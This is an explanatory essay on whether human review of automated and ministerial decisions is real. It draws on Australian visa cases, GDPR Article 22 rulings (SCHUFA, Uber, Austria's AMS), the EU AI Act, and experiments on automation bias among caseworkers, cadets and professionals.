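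Recorded times can show that a reviewer didn't read something, but not that they did. Eleven minutes is too short to read 130 pages, but the papers could have sat on the desk for 69 minutes without anyone opening them. The same is true of an AI agent's approval log that records when each prompt appeared and when the user answered. An answer after one second shows that the user didn't read a long script, but an answer after ten minutes may only mean that the user was away.

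### The evidence courts use

Judges in these cases look at ordinary office records to find out:

- how long the official had between receiving the papers and signing
- what the papers contained, and whether they directed the official to read further
- who wrote the reasons, and whether the official changed them
- whether the official had a real alternative to the proposed decision
- whether anyone who knew what had happened gave evidence

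Signing someone else's reasons proves less than one might expect. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister's lawyers failed to properly dispute a list of alleged facts, so the court treated the facts as admitted. According to the list, other people wrote the reasons for every visa cancellation and refusal that the minister personally decided over about 15 months, and he signed them all unchanged. Folau argued that the drafts could hardly have matched the minister's own thinking every time.

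Two of the judges called the practice a cause for concern and wrote that a minister may not "merely rubber stamp" a department's reasons. All three still dismissed the appeal. Folau had no evidence of how long the minister had spent on his file. The minister had received the relevant material, chosen the option to cancel, and signed and dated it. The court had to decide what happened in one case, and a few timestamps from that case would have been more useful evidence than 15 months of unchanged drafts.

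The admitted facts also don't show that the minister approved every proposal. They cover only cases in which he cancelled or refused a visa, and leave out any in which he read the department's papers and let the person stay.

The forms in all of these cases listed alternatives. Chetcuti's had four options, only one of which was to cancel the visa. But in Carrascalao's case the department had drafted reasons only for cancelling, so any other choice would have meant extra work. It would also have released a man the minister's office wanted to keep in detention. A form with several options shows that the official could have decided differently, which Australia's job-seeker payment system did not allow, but the official may still have signed it without considering the others.

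### What courts won't examine

Courts presume that officials have acted properly, and the person who challenges a decision has to prove otherwise. The judges in Carrascalao's case wrote that they would need clear evidence to find that a minister had failed to consider a case. Few people can get such evidence. The detailed timeline in that case existed partly because the court's chief justice had ordered the government to explain why it hadn't released the men immediately.

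In the United States, courts usually don't let people who challenge a decision question the official about how it was made. The stockyard traders in the Morgan litigation did question the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he had studied the record. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that this should never have happened, because courts should no more probe an official's reasoning than a judge's. In 1971 it allowed an exception for cases with strong signs of bad faith or improper behaviour. The rule is reasonable, since senior officials could otherwise spend much of their time in court. But it also means that people who have a right to have the official consider the evidence have little chance of finding out whether that happened.

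Delegation is also lawful in most cases. In Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), an English court accepted that a civil servant could requisition a factory on behalf of a minister who had never considered the matter, because no minister could personally make every decision in their department. A more senior decision-maker isn't always better for the person affected. Two judges of the Federal Court of Australia pointed out in Folau's case that if a junior official had made the decision, he could have had a tribunal decide the matter afresh. He lost that right because the minister made the decision himself.

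The law also gives ministers a good deal of freedom in how they inform themselves. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), a High Court of Australia case, the minister had read a 13-page submission and 15 pages of draft reasons, but none of the 213 pages of letters and other material behind them. The reasons he signed incorrectly stated that he had considered the documents.

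The lower courts held that the minister should have read McQueen's representations himself. One was McQueen's handwritten answer about his children and his risk of reoffending, and the judges thought a reader might get a different impression from seeing it in his own writing. The High Court of Australia unanimously allowed the minister's appeal. It did not doubt that the original letters might be more persuasive, but that alone did not make it unlawful to leave them unread. Norman Waterhouse's *Does a decision maker need to read all relevant documents*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the minister could rely on the department's summary even though the result was, in effect, deportation.

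| Person affected | Papers supplied | Evidence of reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrascalao and Taulahi (2017) | About 700 pages | At most 43 minutes for both files | Minister lost |
| Folau (2017) | A briefing paper with attachments | No record of the time spent | Minister won |
| Chetcuti (2019) | About 130 pages | Probably no more than 11 minutes | Minister lost, 2–1 |
| McQueen (2024) | 28 pages of summary and draft reasons, with 213 pages behind them | Read only the 28 pages | Minister won |

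After McQueen's case, a court would presumably focus less on the 700 pages in Carrascalao's case and more on the 41 that the minister most needed to read. The summary's quality also matters more. The judges in Carrascalao's case warned that a seriously deficient summary can undermine a decision, and that an argument may lose some of its force when summarised. An official who reads only the summary will also struggle to notice what it leaves out, as ministers found with the Robodebt proposal. Boughey (2024) notes in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* that some ministers engage closely with their briefings while others seem to be doing a "tick and flick".

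### A lawful decision can still be wrong

Judges worry that a test of whether an official considered a case properly can easily become a test of whether the official got it right. In *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court of Australia warned against using phrases such as "active intellectual process" to review whether a decision was right. Officials must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what a person has submitted, but the effort this takes depends on how long, clear and relevant the submission is, and they decide how much weight to give it. A court can still step in if an official overlooks or misunderstands an important argument the person clearly made.

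That case shows how little this can guarantee. The plaintiff had lost his visa after a prison sentence for assault, and wrote that he would be tortured and killed if Australia sent him back to South Sudan. An official noted the claim but did not decide whether Australia had a duty not to return him, because he could raise the question in an application for a different visa. The majority held that this was lawful, while Justice Edelman dissented in an opinion he called "A sentence of death" (Honnery, 2022, *Justice deferred*).

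Some bad decisions are unlawful for reasons unrelated to how carefully anyone considered them. Robodebt's debts, which Carney describes as legally "irrational", are an example. A judge can reject averaged income as proof of a debt without knowing how long an official spent on the file.

Winning in court often gets a person only a second decision from the same official. Before Carrascalao and Taulahi won their first case, the immigration department's general counsel had written to the minister's office that the remedy, if the government lost, was "to make a fresh decision that complies with the particular criticisms in the judgment". A minister who then read all 700 pages with an open mind could lawfully have cancelled both visas again.

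## Data-protection law on when human involvement counts

In the visa cases, judges asked whether a minister had considered the papers before signing. European data-protection law covers the related problem of decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Stopping a welfare payment would meet that test, as would automatically refusing an online credit application, an example given in the regulation.

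The right works as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. It must also explain the logic involved.

### Why organisations want a reviewer on paper

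*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that a decision isn't "solely" automated, and so falls outside Article 22, if a person takes a real part in it. An agency that automates its debt notices can therefore try to avoid the ban and the extra duties by having an employee confirm each notice. This costs the agency least if the employee confirms notices quickly, for example 1,000 a day.

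Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 are meant to close this loophole. Under them, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer can have either authority or competence without the other. Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides had no authority in practice, however well they understood a case. The temporary staff who suspended child benefit in Britain lacked competence, at least in their employer's view.

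The right to ask for human review after a decision is a poor substitute for proper review beforehand, because most people don't use such rights, as Michigan's many unchallenged fraud findings showed.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the lending decisions.

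The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023. The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) runs as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it affects the person seriously.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
3. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
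4. When a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the consumer seriously.
5. The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, so the applicant could be left without an explanation.

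The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and did not examine how any bank employee had handled an application. Like an approval rate, that description can't show whether a loan officer copied every low score or read each file and independently reached the same conclusion. This seems acceptable because the judges had to decide who owed OQ an explanation, not how carefully anyone had reviewed her application.

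The ruling matters to welfare agencies because they also make decisions that begin with a score. According to a Dutch Senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2025), it covers any decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human makes the final decision.

### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud. It said that staff on a risk team in Kraków then investigated by hand, following internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation and found meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated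 decision making Uber*.

In April 2023 the appeal judges concluded that Uber had not shown its employees' reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. There was also no sign that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based its decision on a conversation with a blocked driver.

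The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the judges found it plausible that a human had really been involved.

It makes sense to look for an interview, because the reviewer can learn something that wasn't in the software's data. But a reviewer can interview a driver after already deciding the case, and another might reach a good decision from trip records alone. The judges' evidence was more useful for detecting that a review was missing than for confirming that one was done well.

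The judges were right not to treat two signatures as enough. If two reviewers each catch 10% of wrong accusations, make their errors independently, and can each block the decision, together they catch 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If they follow the same protocol and overlook the same errors, they still catch only 10%.

The Dutch regulator later found that Uber had no human reviewer at an earlier step. In August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these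 deactivations.

Uber has appealed. It maintains that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't answer the complaint about temporary suspensions, because drivers lose income while they can't work. Dutch parents and Australian job seekers also lost money while they waited for a review.

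### Austria's job-seeker scores

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a program that used data such as age, sex, education and work history to estimate a job seeker's chances of finding work. It sorted people into three groups, which would influence the support they received. A counsellor could change the result, much as in Poland.

The Austrian data-protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. It was not convinced that the counsellor's role would prevent people from simply adopting the computer's result. That December the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban, reasoning that counsellors had the final say and that the AMS had instructed and trained them in how to use the score.

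The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It held that even though the counsellor had the final say, the calculation could itself be an automated decision if the calculated chances largely determined what counsellors did. It sent the case back to the lower court to establish how much influence the score had.

Asking how much the score influences decisions is more useful than asking whether an override button exists, since Polish counsellors had one and hardly ever used it. But the score's influence is hard to assess when a regulator has stopped the system before its full launch, because there is little practice to examine. It would also depend on things that can change later, such as how long counsellors have for each interview.

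| Court | Human in the process | What the judges asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Two members of Uber's risk team | Did staff investigate and agree? | Yes, on Uber's explanation |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | The same team | Can Uber show how staff influenced each decision? | No for three drivers, plausibly yes for one |
| CJEU, 2023 | Whoever decides at the lender | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Yes, on the German court's description |
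| Austrian Supreme Administrative Court, 2023 | An employment counsellor | Does the score largely determine what counsellors do? | The lower court must find out |

### Newer rules in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

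Under the new wording, HM Revenue & Customs would struggle to argue that its child benefit suspensions were not automated, because staff made them without checking the payroll evidence.

The same Act makes automation easier. Most automated decisions with serious effects are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An agency now has less to gain from a nominal reviewer, so it might be more honest about what it has automated, but it also has less reason to pay for genuine review.

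The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, has long advised in its AI guidance that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider other factors, and be able to go against it. This advice does not cover how a reviewer's screen should present a recommendation that might be wrong.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of handling uncertain predictions under UK law. An organisation can withhold them from the reviewer or show them with a yellow warning flag. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A prediction at 90% has an entropy of 0.47 and one at 60% has 0.97, so an entropy threshold of 0.9 would affect only the second.

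Withholding uncertain predictions could amount to unlawful discrimination. Models are often less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so members of those groups would more often go through a slower process without the model's help. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider flagging uncertain predictions legally preferable, but don't claim to know whether it improves decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions hides the risk rating in all the advance-payment cases its staff review, so this difference in treatment doesn't arise among them.

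The Dutch guidance of July 2025 is more practical. Its questions for organisations cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives time pressure and an unclear system as examples of what can affect the outcome. Assessors must also consider all relevant factors, including any the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Under this guidance, the Polish counsellors' hurried interviews would be a problem even if every counsellor had full authority.

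The regulator has applied similar reasoning to agencies that use algorithms to choose which cases to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that agencies may do this without a special law if they address the risk of discrimination beforehand, re-check it periodically, and then have a person meaningfully assess each case. The regulator repeated the conditions about discrimination in a later letter to the tax authority, which ran the childcare benefit scheme. The childcare model would not have met these conditions because of its nationality factor and automatic suspensions.

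### The AI Act names automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Coding agents normally aren't high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological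 bias it names.

The Act sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Uber case, which also involved two signatures, is a reason to insist that the two checks are in fact separate.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026 but postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus:

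| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Article 14 for listed high-risk uses, including public benefits | December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

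Until December 2027, a European benefit claimant who doubts that anyone reviewed their case therefore has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

### Can anyone enforce this?

A claimant outside the agency rarely knows what the reviewer did. The claimant shouldn't have to prove it, because the GDPR makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies. That principle helps explain why Uber lost to three of the drivers. Uber could not show that anyone in Kraków had done more than click without thinking, so the drivers did not have to prove that the review was inadequate.

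People's rights to information are strongest when a decision is automated, so an organisation that claims a human was involved can also claim that it does not have to explain the logic. The driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost the claim for information, according to BDK Advokati. The others won the right to an explanation but had trouble getting one. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by their union, ADCU. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes 31 pages of draft guidance on such explanations, but this guidance also concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement.

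A regulator can break this circle by inspecting the company's systems, as the Dutch authority did. But the fine came six years after CNIL received the drivers' complaint in 2020.

The AI Act's awareness requirement has a different weakness. People who know about automation bias may still follow the machine, and experiments cast doubt on how much a warning helps. It is also hard to prove that the bias affected a particular decision because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, one would often need to know the correct decision. For a prediction about whether someone will find work, there may be no answer to check against at the time.

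In the Act's defence, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand and reject the output, as well as be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could then require a provider to test its screen design with real users, which would probably help more than a paragraph about bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

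Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, but the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, is the one that can fix the problem, because it controls the reviewer's workload, targets and manager. For example, a software company could supply an excellent screen to an employment office that allows only four minutes for an interview.

Article 26 of the Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The GDPR also applies to the agency that makes the decision, whatever its supplier has done. On paper, these rules together cover most of the gap. But they don't set a minimum time per case or protect a reviewer whose overrides annoy a manager, so a lot depends on whether regulators treat rushed reviews or pressure from managers as evidence that a review wasn't meaningful.

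### Questions for any approver

The rulings and guidance can be turned into questions to ask about a benefits officer, a member of Uber's risk team or a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands:

1. Has anything already happened by the time the approver sees the case? Uber's fine concerned drivers who had already lost access to work.
2. Can the approver refuse, and what happens to approvers who do? Formal authority is worth little if a manager punishes its use.
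3. Does the approver understand both the system's output and the subject of the decision?
4. What can the approver see besides the machine's answer? The Dutch guidance expects factors that the algorithm left out.
5. How much time does the approver have for each case?
6. Has the person affected had a chance to respond? This distinguished the fourth Uber driver from the other three.
7. How often does the final decision differ from the machine's answer, and why? SCHUFA and the Austrian case both turn on how strongly people follow a score.
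8. What record shows how the approver influenced this particular decision?

A programmer at a permission prompt does well on the second question, because choosing "no" blocks the command, and usually on the first, as long as the agent waits for an answer. The fourth is harder when the prompt shows only a script's name. The eighth is harder still, because a log that contains only "approved" is roughly the evidence that Uber brought to court. The sixth will often go unasked when, for example, an agent wants to delete a branch that colleagues share.

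Article 22 itself would rarely apply to that programmer, since deleting a branch isn't normally a decision about a person based on their data. It could apply if the agent rejected job applications or closed customers' accounts. The company would then need to answer these questions before it told a regulator that a human had made the decision.

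## Experiments on how officials respond to automated advice

Data-protection law is based on the assumption that a competent reviewer with enough time and authority will notice when a computer is wrong. Experiments can test this directly because the researchers prepare the advice and know which of it is wrong. They can then count how often people accept wrong advice, which override records alone can't show.

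### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who worked for nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on the rules for food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. One question, for example, was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance and made 0 to 21 of the 45 wrong, depending on the participant.

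Caseworkers without help answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, raised the score by 8 percentage points. These averages hide the effect of a single wrong suggestion. Some participants saw wrong suggestions on 35 of the questions, and on those the share of correct answers was:

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
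|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which three in four caseworkers could answer without help.

From the table one can work out how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If a share p of its suggestions are right, caseworkers will answer 85.4p + 29.7(1 − p) per cent of the easy questions correctly. That beats the 75% they manage alone only if p is above 0.81. For hard questions the threshold is just 0.17. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would therefore help with hard questions and do harm on easy ones. (The calculation assumes that people treat each suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is overall. That fits the results, since caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. But with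 only four easy questions, 0.81 is a rough figure.)

The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate a chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also rejected a lot of correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

When the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers gave the right answer 18.5% of the time. They may have rejected wrong suggestions more often than that, because some of them probably rejected the suggestion and then chose a different wrong answer. But they also rejected at least 27% of the right suggestions, so these figures don't show that they rejected wrong suggestions more often than right ones. If they didn't, their rejections were about as useful as random ones.

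The test was harder than ordinary work in some ways, because the researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies commonly make and asked people not to look anything up. About 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted too, and excluding them gave similar results. The participants advise applicants rather than decide claims, so an official who handles food stamps all day might do better.

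### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did an online exercise in identifying targets. Each cadet made an identification, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries who did the same exercise earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how far the advice deserved to be trusted.

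Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training, which includes working with AI, helps explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets might have done better even without the training. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and the exercise took a median of 12 minutes with no lives at stake. The study is decent evidence that some groups are less easily misled than others, but weak evidence that a course on AI would make benefits officers harder to mislead.

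### A teacher's score that most people rejected

Older experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to a computer more than to a human expert. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) had participants play members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Participants saw a human resources officer's written assessment of each teacher and a predicted performance score from 1 to 10. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

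| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the February 2020 experiment, the source of the score made no difference. The March experiment gave the same result, though the table shows a small gap that could easily be due to chance. The civil servants in the 2021 experiment trusted the algorithm less than the consultants.

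The March experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% (about 35 of 409) followed the score against the teacher with the Dutch surname, compared with 12.3% (about 47 of 383) against El Amrani. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Algorithmic advice did not make the tendency stronger.

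The civil servants did not show this pattern. They were less likely to follow the score against El Amrani (5.0%) than against a teacher with a Dutch name (8.3%). They took the survey weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They add that the civil servants may have given the answers they thought looked best, since a panel linked to the government had invited them. Both explanations are plausible, but the original effect was so small that it may have been due to chance.

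The experiment shows that people don't automatically obey a score when a written assessment beside it points the other way. The table doesn't show that nine out of ten people catch a computer's errors, because the experiment had no correct answer. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate, so anyone who rejected it may have been ignoring good advice.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found somewhat similar behaviour among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Such officers could stop a faulty recommendation that looks wrong to them, but probably not one that repeats their own mistake.

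### Fair and unfair recommendations in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing each time between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

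One group chose without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They also showed participants how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

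Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

The Joint Research Centre has described this result in two ways that seem to conflict but are both accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Centre's policy design team, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The team's later article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose people choosing between a man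 and a woman would pick the man in 48 of 100 pairs. If the AI switches five of their choices from the woman to the man, they pick him in 53, so the bias now favours men even though people ignored the AI most of the time.

Participants also had a financial reason to follow the unfair AI. It predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by obeying either of them every time. The 13 participants interviewed afterward described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An overseer who is paid for results can't be expected to put fairness first, even if a law depends on it.

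### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan used earlier evidence of this kind to attack the rules themselves. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. They include the GDPR, a Canadian rule that a human must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a law in Washington State that requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition. The argument has four steps:

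1. These policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.
2. This protects the public only if the person can notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The vast majority of research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

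Green proposes that an agency be required to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. Green doesn't want to remove the human and leave the algorithm in charge.

The caseworkers' results and the Joint Research Centre's experiment support the third step, but other results count against it. Call screeners in Allegheny County followed faulty risk scores less often than correct ones, and a trial in another American child protection agency found large benefits when workers used a score without deferring to it.

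*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on that trial, which ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, a team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose team could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of their families overall.

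The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they weren't simply following the number. The score came mainly from a family's past contact with the agency and took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Before the trial, workers had practised on examples where the score was misleading. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law required an investigation.

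The trial is strong evidence that a score can improve human decisions, but weaker evidence on whether humans can correct a score, because it only compared teams with and without the tool. No family had its case decided by the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills therefore had to infer from the data how the algorithm would have done by itself, and they estimate that the teams did better.

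A trial in Peru's environmental enforcement agency also suggests that tools work better when they leave people with a decision to make. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm drew up the lists. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned separately, raised the share by about 4 points. The trial measured punctuality, so it doesn't show whether the analysts' decisions improved.

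Green's third step is therefore too sweeping, because some people in some arrangements do correct errors. But the policy conclusion still holds. If oversight works in a Colorado team meeting and fails in a Los Angeles chatbot test, a law that requires only "a human" would permit both arrangements, so the agency should have to show which one its arrangement resembles.

### Why the results differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Differences in these three factors account for much of the disagreement among these experiments.

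A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The caseworkers' agreement with the chatbot didn't change with its quality, but 45 questions may be too few to learn how accurate it was. The review's finding is bad news for AI agents' permission prompts, because most proposed actions are harmless and people may stop checking them carefully.

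The studies also differed in whether the person knew something the machine didn't. The Colorado teams had the allegation, and the Dutch participants had a written assessment. But the caseworkers had only their memory of complicated rules, so when a suggestion contradicted it, they had nothing else to check.

Disagreeing with automated advice takes more effort or carries more professional risk in some systems than in others. Colorado's workers faced no professional consequences for not using the score, and rejecting a teacher's score took one click, but Polish counsellors had to justify every override in writing. None of these experiments varied the effort or professional risk of disagreeing while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence that these factors matter comes mostly from the field.

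The choice of participants also matters. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, all of which used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found the bias paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying, to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

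### Which remedies have worked

Explaining automated advice is the most popular remedy, but it has a poor record. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in AI recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, all participants with AI support saw which characteristics had raised or lowered a grade, yet they followed the unfair AI as much as the fair one. The explanations may still have helped a little, because the experiment had no group that used the AI without them.

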